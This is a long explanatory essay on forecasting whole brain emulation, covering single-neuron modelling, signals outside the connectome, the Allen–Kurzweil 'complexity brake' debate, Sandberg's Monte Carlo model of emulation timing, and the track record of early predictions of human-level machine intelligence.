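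Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial network has to be to copy one neuron. They fed patterns of input spikes to a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond. For a point neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough, but the rat neuron model took seven layers of 128 units each. That larger network scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, because each one's response depends on what neighbouring synapses are doing.

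The artificial network's seven layers of 128 units make 896 in total, and ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre at the Hebrew University, puts the figure at 600 to 900 artificial neurons for each real one. How this discovery moves the date depends on what the forecast had assumed. A forecaster who had assumed one unit per neuron might conclude that the computing needed had risen 896-fold, which is 9.8 doublings, or about 20 years if computing power doubles every two years. One who had planned on running the detailed model would move the date earlier, because the artificial network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the model it copied.

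Much of the 896-fold increase also came from an unsuitable choice of network. Beniaguev's network used about 10 million adjustable numbers to model the rat cell. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) described a model of the same cell that was just as accurate with 53,000. It has a handful of internal memories, each fading at its own rate, and a small network that combines the inputs. A version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only 8,000 adjustable numbers. That is about six for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs, and almost any model has to store at least one number per synapse. Computing time doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the count of adjustable numbers, so this 1,250-fold reduction doesn't convert directly into years.

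A simple point neuron is still inadequate, since it has one internal memory and Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 to predict the spikes well. Human cells may need more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that artificial networks of a given size predict human neurons less accurately than rat ones, because human dendrites are larger and more branched and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply. The accuracy threshold is also rather arbitrary, since it is roughly what Beniaguev's own network reached. Nobody knows whether 86 billion simulated cells of that accuracy would reproduce a brain faithfully, or how much of its neurons' computing power a living brain uses.

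### Signals outside the wiring

A discovery about the worm *C. elegans* may affect the date more than any of this, because it concerns data. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They engineered worms whose neurons react to light and glow when active, held the animals still, and aimed a laser at a different neuron every 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

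The team then simulated the same experiment in a model built from the wiring diagram. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones. But over all the pairs, the model did worse than predicting the average response every time. When the researchers let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, the fit improved but remained poor.

Part of the mismatch comes from signals that bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides properly, activity matched the wiring somewhat better. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, some in under a second. One neuron, RID, produced strong responses in three types of cell that it does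 not connect to directly. The shortest routes from RID to those cells through the wiring depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm wiring maps.

The engineered worms were sluggish, moving at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so their signalling may be abnormal too. Wrong assumptions about timing in the model could also explain some of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting peptides may work especially well in a very small animal, and that distance could make them slower or weaker in a mammal's brain. If so, the problem is smaller in mammals than the worm results imply. Modellers are slowly starting to use the atlas as a test. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) compares the atlas with groups of neurons from a simulation and finds that the groupings differ, but acknowledges that the simulation includes no signals outside the synapses.

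A modeller would like to have such an atlas for every brain, but the method doesn't scale up. At one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron just once would take:

| Animal | Neurons | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (head only) | 188 | 94 minutes |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 48 days |
| Mouse | 70 million | 67 years |
| Human | 86 billion | 82,000 years |

Stimulating many neurons at once would shorten this, but not by enough for a human brain. A more practical method is to infer the hidden signals from molecules. In most of the 53 pairs, one cell has a peptide and the other has a matching receptor, and labels could reveal both in dead tissue. Neuropeptides and silent synapses are therefore both reasons to build a connectome that shows molecules as well as shapes.

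Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also belong in the model. Yu Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming stopped moving the scenery. The fish struggled and then gave up. As they struggled, neurons that release norepinephrine signalled the failures, and calcium built up in glial cells called astrocytes. Activating the astrocytes made the fish stop swimming, and disabling them made the fish less likely to give up. Alex Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that the astrocytes then release ATP, which breaks down into adenosine, and that the adenosine suppresses swimming. Katheryn Lefton and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*,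 found a similar chain of signals in mice.

A model made only of neurons could imitate giving up, but by a different process from the fish's, so it would fail as an emulation in that respect. Adding glia should take little extra computation, because their calcium changes over seconds, not milliseconds. Measuring them would add more work, because the human brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, and recording both doubles the number of cells. At the pace since 2008, one doubling takes about two and a half years, which is a small delay compared with many others. The larger uncertainty is what else about glia researchers would need to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues still list glia among the features whose importance is poorly understood.

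### What can a model do without?

Some findings have made the task look easier, and the best example comes from the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and response time, and that all synapses from one given type to another have the same strength. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a model without the wiring. They set these numbers by training the model to detect motion, which they believed was the circuit's function, and used no recordings of neural activity.

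The team checked the result against 26 published studies. For 32 of the cell types, experimenters know whether the cells respond more to brightening or to dimming, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The model also identified the neurons that detect the direction of motion. When the researchers kept the real wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted the responses to light and dark but predicted the responses to direction poorly. Training on the task with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect also gave poor predictions.

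Here, knowing what the circuit does took the place of hundreds of measurements. That depends on somebody being able to say what a circuit is for, and few parts of the human brain have such a clear job. The fly's visual system is also exceptionally regular, so the team could treat it as one small circuit repeated 721 times. The test was also easier than the worm's, because the model only had to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, rather than how strongly it will respond to any other cell.

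Another reduction in the work comes from a much older study of the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million three-cell versions of the circuit with different cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range of real lobsters, although their settings often had little in common.

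A generic emulation is easier to build if many settings produce the right behaviour, because researchers don't have to find the exact ones and some measurement errors will do no harm. Lappalainen and colleagues benefited from this, since their 50 training runs arrived at different settings and the best runs still made good predictions.

If 450,000 circuits produce the same rhythm, researchers can't tell from a recording of it which one a particular lobster has, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy an individual. The difference may not matter until conditions change, but then two circuits with the same rhythm may respond differently to a hormone or a rise in temperature, or learn different things. Pooling data from several animals doesn't necessarily help. In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002), Jorge Golowasch and colleagues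 showed that averaging the settings of model neurons that behave alike can produce a model that behaves differently. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers often can't determine a model's settings from passive recordings alone, and will also have to disturb neurons and see what happens.

### The complexity brake

If most discoveries raised the requirements, the goal might move away as fast as researchers approached it. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045.

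Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers aren't enough, because somebody has to write the programs that would make them intelligent. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes they considered: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain would require neuroscience to accelerate greatly, and they saw no sign of that. Duplicating it would require knowing how the parts behave as well as where they are. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison to a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. AI research, the third route, did not seem to be improving exponentially.

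They gave two reasons why understanding would come slowly. The first is that insight is irregular. In the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", and that new theories force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. The second is the "complexity brake", which means that scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. An extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) applies this to the brain, where scientists keep finding more variation among neurons as they look more closely.

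Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes him at length. He accepted that single projects are unpredictable but argued that their combined progress can be predicted, just as the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas whose molecules move at random. He denied that every circuit in the brain could be unique. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design, so the design can't hold more information than the genome, which is tens of millions of bytes once the repetition is removed. That much information can produce about 100 trillion connections only if the brain's wiring is highly repetitive, and he thought the cortex contained around a billion similar pattern-recognizers.

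The comparison with a gas works when many small contributions average out, as they may in the price of computing. It works less well when a project depends on one discovery, such as which molecules a model must include, because there is nothing to average.

Kurzweil's genome argument is partly right. Repetition reduces the number of things to measure, and Lappalainen's 734 numbers show by how much in the most repetitive part of a fly's brain. But Kurzweil's argument concerns a brain's design, not its contents. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he puts the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes and estimates that the data on one human brain's connections would be a million times larger, or 23 trillion bytes. That is probably too low. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where 100 trillion connections lead would fill about 450 trillion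 bytes. Kurzweil himself says that experience adds a lot of information, and copying a particular person would require all of it.

A short design can also be very hard to understand. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers objects that the genome is a collection of molecular tools and not a plan of the brain, which takes shape through cell interactions that biologists barely understand. Research on the worm supports his objection. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, which fit into 25 million bytes uncompressed, close to Kurzweil's figure for the human brain. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and nearly all of its genome since 1998, but they still can't explain how its whole nervous system works.

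The complexity brake has a mixed record too. Randi's atlas fits it very well, because closer study of the best-mapped nervous system revealed a layer of signals that the map doesn't show. The work on single neurons doesn't fit, since a later and better model needed about a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as the first. The filopodia finding raised the estimated number of silent synapses but also made them easier to spot. Allen and Greaves didn't measure how fast the difficulties grow compared with the means of solving them, and AI Impacts reasonably objects that without such a measure, "slow" doesn't imply "not by 2045".

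### Does copying require understanding?

Engineers could avoid the complexity brake if they could copy a brain without understanding it. In a section of the roadmap headed "Little need for whole-system understanding", Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers who have the parts and their local rules don't need to know why a piece of cortex has the structure it has, or how its activity amounts to thought. If rhythms across the brain turn out to be important, for instance, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not its makers expected them. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) likewise replies to Allen that scanning lets people model things they don't understand, and that scanners are improving exponentially.

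Kurzweil did not use this defence. He told Allen that he had never proposed simulating a brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wanted to study how types of neurons and modules work, and to use those principles to build AI.

Allen and Greaves are also closer to the roadmap than they appear. They say that a copyist must know how the parts behave, and Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that scientists can understand the parts well enough to simulate them accurately. The roadmap even says that emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, because researchers have to recognize which data are relevant and need some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test the result. The two pairs disagree about how hard the parts are to understand. Evidence from the worm supports Allen and Greaves on this point, because nobody could have written the correct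 local rules for its neurons from the wiring diagram, and the missing signals became clear only when somebody stimulated the cells.

Cannon expects better scanners to supply such facts, and suggests capturing the brain's activity with functional MRI, a poor choice because it can't distinguish single neurons. But his general point holds, because researchers can sometimes use data in place of understanding. Spieler's model predicts a neuron's spikes without representing its ion channels, and its makers say that its individual settings have no direct biological meaning. However, it learned from a simulated cell that could supply as many examples as they wanted, and living cells supply far fewer. Lappalainen's team had no recordings to fit, so they relied on their understanding of what the circuit does. The less researchers can measure, the more they have to understand, so anyone who bases a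 forecast on copying has to assume very good measurements.

Fifteen years after the exchange, Allen and Greaves look right so far about the brain, since no emulation of any animal exists. The complexity brake is only part of the reason. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and many of the delays come from data nobody has collected.

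Allen and Greaves's argument about AI has failed. They held that software of this kind would need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. By late 2026, language models built without that understanding were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Kurzweil had noted in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, although he still expected brain research to speed it up. Allen and Greaves's point that insight comes irregularly has held up better than the conclusion they drew from it. They expected unpredictable breakthroughs to cause delay, but such breakthroughs may also come early.

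## How is a date for brain emulation calculated?

Forecasting a date for brain emulation means putting a number on each requirement, even those that depend on insights nobody can schedule. The most explicit attempt came from Anders Sandberg, who had written the 2008 roadmap with Nick Bostrom. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), he gave a 50% chance that the first human brain emulation would run before 2064, if one ever does. He defined this as a scanned human brain running in real time on computers that cost at most a billion dollars. He published his assumptions, so readers can see how much each one contributes to the result.

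### One run of the model

Monte Carlo sampling is a way of calculating with quantities that nobody knows exactly. The forecaster gives each unknown a range of values and decides how likely each part of the range is. A computer then picks a value for every unknown at random, works out the resulting date, and repeats the process with new values. Sandberg's program did this 100,000 times. The estimated chance of emulation before a given year is the share of runs that give an earlier date.

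A run starts with the level of detail that an emulation needs. Sandberg centred this on ion channels and currents, close to the 2007 workshop's consensus. He gave it a standard deviation of one level, so about two-thirds of runs fall within one level of the centre. The level determines how much computing the emulation takes. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the roadmap's figures for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Going from the lowest figure to the highest takes about 50 doublings of computing power, or a century if each doubling takes two years.

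Next, the program draws a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform in the logarithm, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion. A thousandfold difference in budget equals about ten doublings, or about 20 years.

The program also needs a future price of computing. Sandberg took historical data on computing power per dollar, compiled by Koh and Magee, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. To get a different future for each run, he resampled the data: the program draws as many points as the dataset contains, but with replacement, so that some points appear twice and others drop out. It then fits the curve again. (Sandberg calls this a form of jackknife sampling, though most statisticians would call it the bootstrap.)

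Suppose a run draws a requirement of 10¹⁶ MIPS (million instructions per second) and a budget of $100 million. The project can start once a dollar buys 10⁸ MIPS. If that run's curve reaches that level in 2048, the run's date for the hardware is 2048.

Scanning and neuroscience have no price curve, so Sandberg used waiting times. He assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would start sometime in the 30 years after 2014. He treated scanning as an engineering job comparable to the Human Genome Project, and drew its duration from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. About 16% of the draws are negative, and the program removes the minus sign. As a result, in nearly a tenth of the runs, a human brain is successfully scanned within two years of the work starting, which is hard to believe.

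Neuroscience here means learning to turn a scan into a working model. Its clock starts in the same year as scanning, but the standard deviation is 30 years. In the run with the 2048 computer, research might start in 2027, scanning might take 9 years and neuroscience 26. The scan is then ready in 2036 and the neuroscience in 2053. Emulation needs all three, so its date is the latest of them:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

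This run would go down as an arrival in 2053, with neuroscience as the bottleneck.

### The last requirement to arrive

The latest of several uncertain dates is later than people tend to expect. Suppose three independent requirements each have a 50% chance of being met by 2050. The chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For a 50% chance of meeting all three by 2050, each would need a chance of about 79% (the cube root of 0.5).

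The effect in years can be large. Suppose each of three requirements is independently equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070. Each then has a median of 2050, so a forecaster who took the latest of the three medians would answer 2050. But the median date for having all three is almost 2062. The extra 12 years arise because at least one of the three will probably arrive after 2050, even without any unusual setback.

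Correlation between the requirements weakens this effect. If all three always arrived together, the chance of having them by 2050 would be 50% instead of 12.5%. If two arrived together and the third was independent, it would be 25%. The real requirements are probably somewhat correlated, since a rich economy or a burst of enthusiasm for brain research would help with all of them, and better scanners give neuroscientists better data. Sandberg's model partly reflects this by giving scanning and neuroscience the same start date. He suggests adding feedback between the two in a later version, which would link them more closely.

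Multiplying probabilities can also make an estimate too low. A forecaster who splits one requirement into five parts, gives each a 50% chance, and multiplies them gets about 3%, although the task is no harder than before. The forecaster first has to estimate how likely each part is given that the others have arrived, which may be near 100% for closely related parts.

### What the 100,000 runs produced

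Sandberg ran the model with two sets of computing data, and then with a plain exponential curve in place of the S-curve:

| | S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | S-curve, Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | not reported |
| Runs that never arrive | 20% | 51% | none |
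| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |

The dates come only from runs that end in an emulation. In the first column, a fifth of the runs fail because computing never becomes cheap enough, so the chance of an emulation by 2064 is half of 80%, or 40%. It doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. In the second column, the chance by 2059 is about 25%, and it never reaches 50% because most runs fail.

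This partly explains why Nordhaus's data give an earlier median than Koh and Magee's, even though they imply much less progress in computing in the long run. Runs that need a great deal of computing tend to fail under Nordhaus's data, whereas under Koh and Magee's they might succeed late, in 2090, for example. The median excludes failed runs, so losing these late dates makes it earlier. Computing also improves faster at first under Nordhaus's data, so about 5% of all runs, including failures, reach emulation before 2040, compared with 2% under Koh and Magee's. The medians alone would misleadingly make Nordhaus's data look better for emulation.

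All of these dates depend on Sandberg's assumptions that brains are computable, that a scan can capture what matters, and that somebody can work out how to interpret the scan. He thought the probability that all three are true could not be estimated, and left it out. For a reader who thinks it is 70%, the 40% chance of emulation by 2064 falls to 28%.

People can easily drop such conditions when they repeat a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the result as about a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 and does not mention the runs that fail. It also credits the result to the 2008 roadmap, which came out six years before the model.

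The number of runs also gives a false impression of accuracy. With 100,000 runs, chance variation in the draws could move the median by only a month or so, but changing the dataset moved it by five years, and changing the shape of the curve moved it by 51. Sandberg writes that alternative data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", which is true of his broader conclusions but can hardly apply to the date. Elsewhere he more candidly describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses. It does at least make those guesses explicit, so other people can replace them.

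### Does computing have a lowest price?

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about an economy of emulated people, praised the model but objected to the S-curve. The curve implies that the price of computing soon reaches a permanent floor. In the version Hanson read, which used Nordhaus's data, prices were close to the floor by about 2040. If the floor is too high for an emulation, growing a brain in a womb will always be cheaper than building one in a factory. Hanson found that very hard to believe. He could accept that progress in computing would slow down, but not that it would stop forever at a price far above biology's, since biology itself seems far from the best possible design.

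He also pointed out that the budget limit never grows. A permanent limit of a billion dollars seems to imply that the economy stops growing too, and even for today the figure is more an assumption than a fact. Raising the limit to $100 billion would bring the hardware forward by about 13 years in the best-funded runs, if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

Hanson complained that Sandberg had not said how many runs fail. The later version of the paper reports that 51% do, so he was probably right to ask. Most of these failures result from using an S-curve, which has to level off somewhere whether or not the data show any sign of it. Past data come almost entirely from the rising part of the curve, so the fitted ceilings are close to arbitrary. With Koh and Magee's data, the middle 90% of the runs put computing power in 2100 anywhere from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar.

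The top of that range is impossible, or at least very strange. Sandberg introduced the S-curve because physics must eventually limit computing, and he cites an estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. At 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, a level that one run in 20 exceeds, one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such computers.

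Sandberg's appendix removes the floor by fitting an exponential curve, which never levels off. He accepts that physical limits need not imply a minimum price, since a rich enough civilization could afford vast resources. The median date for emulation then moves later, to 2115. The exponential has a single growth rate for the whole history of computing, so it follows the slow long-term average and misses the faster growth after 2000. The return of the demanding runs can't be the main reason for the later median, because only a quarter of the exponential runs reach emulation by 2101.

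Hanson's objection is sound, but the floor mostly affects whether emulation ever arrives. The date depends much more on how fast computing improves over the next few decades. Sandberg agrees that fitting a faster exponential to recent data alone would move the hardware forecast earlier, and that the date would then depend on scanning and neuroscience. He is wary of doing this because a forecaster who can choose where the recent trend begins can get nearly any growth rate.

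The price of computers also excludes electricity. Sandberg estimated power use separately by extending the trend in operations per joule, and found that most emulations would use far more power than a living brain. Some would need more than the whole world generates, but the model still counts them as having arrived.

### Arriving suddenly, with computers to spare

The last requirement to be met also affects how emulation arrives. If it is hardware, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals and everybody could see that a human brain needed only a bigger machine. There would also be only one emulation at first, because running it would take all the computing its makers could afford.

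If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers are stuck. Suppose the hardware for one emulation is affordable in 2040, but nobody learns how to interpret a scan until 2060. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the original budget would pay for about a thousand emulations in 2060. It could instead pay for one that ran much faster than a person, though its speed would be limited once the work couldn't be divided among more processors. People outside the field might have dismissed the idea after decades without visible progress, and then see the first emulation and the thousandth in the same year.

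Sandberg and Carl Shulman had made this argument about artificial intelligence a few years earlier. According to *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), which summarizes their talk, ideas may limit progress more than machines do, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Ten thousand researchers therefore probably can't do in one year what a thousand would do in ten. If the ideas come late, there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning far more computing power than a single mind requires. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and gradual, and noted that the overhang applies to brain emulation too.

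In his own model, the late arrivals are mostly the ones where hardware comes last, and these are gradual. This is partly because he assumes that scanning research starts within 30 years, so neuroscience can finish before the hardware is ready in the scenarios where computing improves most slowly. It is also because computing follows an S-curve in the model, and surplus computing power stops building up once computing stops getting cheaper. A late and gradual arrival is therefore quite possible if progress in computing slows down enough.

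The 2014 paper measures the surplus by how many emulations a million dollars can run on the day the first one works. Sandberg chose a million because emulations start to compete with human workers at about that price. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number lies between a thousandth and one. When scanning or neuroscience is last, it can be very large. The most typical runs stay below a thousand, but the top quarter of runs reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, enough for one dollar to pay for more emulated people than there are people alive. Sandberg questions how seriously to take these extremes, which occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes very late.

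### The comparison that comes too late

Forecasters usually estimate how long a project will take by looking at similar projects. This works fairly well for scanning, where the task is to scale up an existing method. Sandberg admits that it probably can't work for interpreting the scans, because nobody will know which projects are similar until researchers have learned what kind of problem interpretation is. By then, the comparison will be of little use for prediction.

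Interpreting scans might take 13 years of well-funded, routine work, as sequencing the human genome did. It might also go unsolved for half a century and then be solved quickly with a method from another field, as predicting how proteins fold was. Sandberg's wide distribution covers both possibilities. But its width reflects how little anyone knows, and the model treats it the same way as the spread in the computing data, which comes from measurements. He suggests dividing the problem into smaller parts, some of which may resemble completed projects.

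### How do the inputs look now?

Sandberg expected large-scale scanning research to start within a 30-year period, and 12 of those years have passed. The closest thing to a start is an American programme that, according to Schons, aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. If this programme doesn't count as the start of work on human brains, the average start date moves from 2029 to 2035.

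Ten years for scanning also looks short without a very large budget, and the model doesn't include a budget for scanning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum analysis, estimates that one of today's electron microscopes would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in ten years would take 19,000 of them. An optimized system using expansion microscopy might cut the work to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined its parts. That cost is still four times the maximum that Sandberg's model allows for computers. Scanning is the last to be ready in only 8% of his main runs, and that share would surely rise if the model included the cost of microscopes.

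Processing power looks better than Sandberg assumed, though hardware looks worse in another respect. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the largest AI clusters of 2025 have roughly enough processing power to run a human-sized brain model, even one with five compartments and realistic ion channels in each neuron. A leading supercomputer costs about $600 million, which is within Sandberg's range. If that much detail is enough, the necessary processing power more or less exists already.

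Sandberg counted only processing, assuming that storage would be sufficient many years earlier. Memory has since become one of the main constraints. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 and find that processing grew about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold. The links between chips have improved even more slowly, by a factor of 1.4 every two years, compared with 3 for processing. Communication held back the Fudan simulation, and a hundredfold gap like that simulation's takes 27 years to close at the pace of the links, compared with about eight at the pace of processing. A hardware date calculated from processing alone could therefore be almost two decades too early, although software that sends fewer messages would reduce the error.

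Slower improvement in memory would also reduce the surplus after a late breakthrough. At the rates of improvement since 2004, a twenty-year wait would allow hundreds of extra emulations if memory is the limit, and tens of thousands if processing is.

Even so, the main barrier today is data rather than hardware, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). This doesn't strictly contradict Sandberg's 56% for hardware, because today's main barrier need not be the last requirement to be met. If an emulation had to represent proteins, hardware could easily be last again, and Sandberg's runs seldom succeed at all above that level. But at the levels the 2007 workshop favoured, computers are close to sufficient, while the data are still far from sufficient.

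The model has no separate entry for recording living brains, which falls under neuroscience. Unlike the rest of neuroscience, recording has a trend that can be extrapolated. Schons puts the best current performance at a million neurons read 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Reading every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion readings a second, which is 860,000 times more. Recording has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate closing the gap would take 85 years. At the faster rate that Zanichelli and colleagues found for 2008 to 2025, it would take about 50. At these rates, an emulation that required a complete recording would not be possible until some time between 2075 and 2110, well after Sandberg's main median.

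The plan is to measure everything in worms, flies and young fish, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, and then apply those rules to a scanned mammal brain. Almost nobody plans to wait until everything can be measured in a mammal's brain, which may be physically impossible because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also predicts that scientists would have to infer what some neurons do, however much computing power they had. There has been some progress in inferring function from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Holler and colleagues in which the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicted its strength.

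If the plan works, a breakthrough in neuroscience would probably be less sudden than Sandberg feared. The rules would have to succeed in a fly and then in a mouse before anyone spent billions on scanning a human brain, and each success would be public for years. But the plan also relies on a discovery, which has no growth rate to extrapolate, in place of a measurement that has one. Nobody knows whether the rules that work in a fish will carry over to a human cortex, or how long it would take to find others if they don't.

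## How have predictions of human-level machine intelligence fared?

Few forecasters of human-level machine intelligence have explained their reasoning as fully as Sandberg did for brain emulation. Most have only named a year, and because such forecasts date back to the 1950s, many of those years have already passed.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about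 1994, give or take ten years.

All of these forecasts failed, but some were more modest than their reputation. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the originals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon had gone on to list work that people would still do best in 1980, including some manual jobs, some problem solving and some face-to-face services. Simon was predicting what machines could do, and he did not expect them to do all of it more cheaply than people. (In the event, they couldn't do it at any price.)

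The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months without help, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981.

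Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a survey, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the next year. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median forecast was therefore between 1992 and 2022, or about 2014 if the answers in the middle group were evenly spread. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet failed. The 50-year limit passed in 2022, but the largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, can still be right. The survey isn't very solid evidence, because Michie wrote little about the method and may not have run the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

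After about 1973, few experts gave dates. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A later search found only three published forecasts of human-level machine intelligence between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in predictions collected by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Wang and Potter had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

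Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. If somebody gave a range, he took the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. If somebody had only given a date for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used that date unchanged, because weaker and stronger predictions were about equally common and he expected the errors to balance.

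The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between them were common. But 34 of the 95, or 36%, fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster made them, which fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. One explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far away for anyone to refute the forecast during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected year of death.

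Two of their other findings do not hold up. They reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 earlier forecasts that had already failed. People often cited these findings as proof that nobody knows anything about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive.

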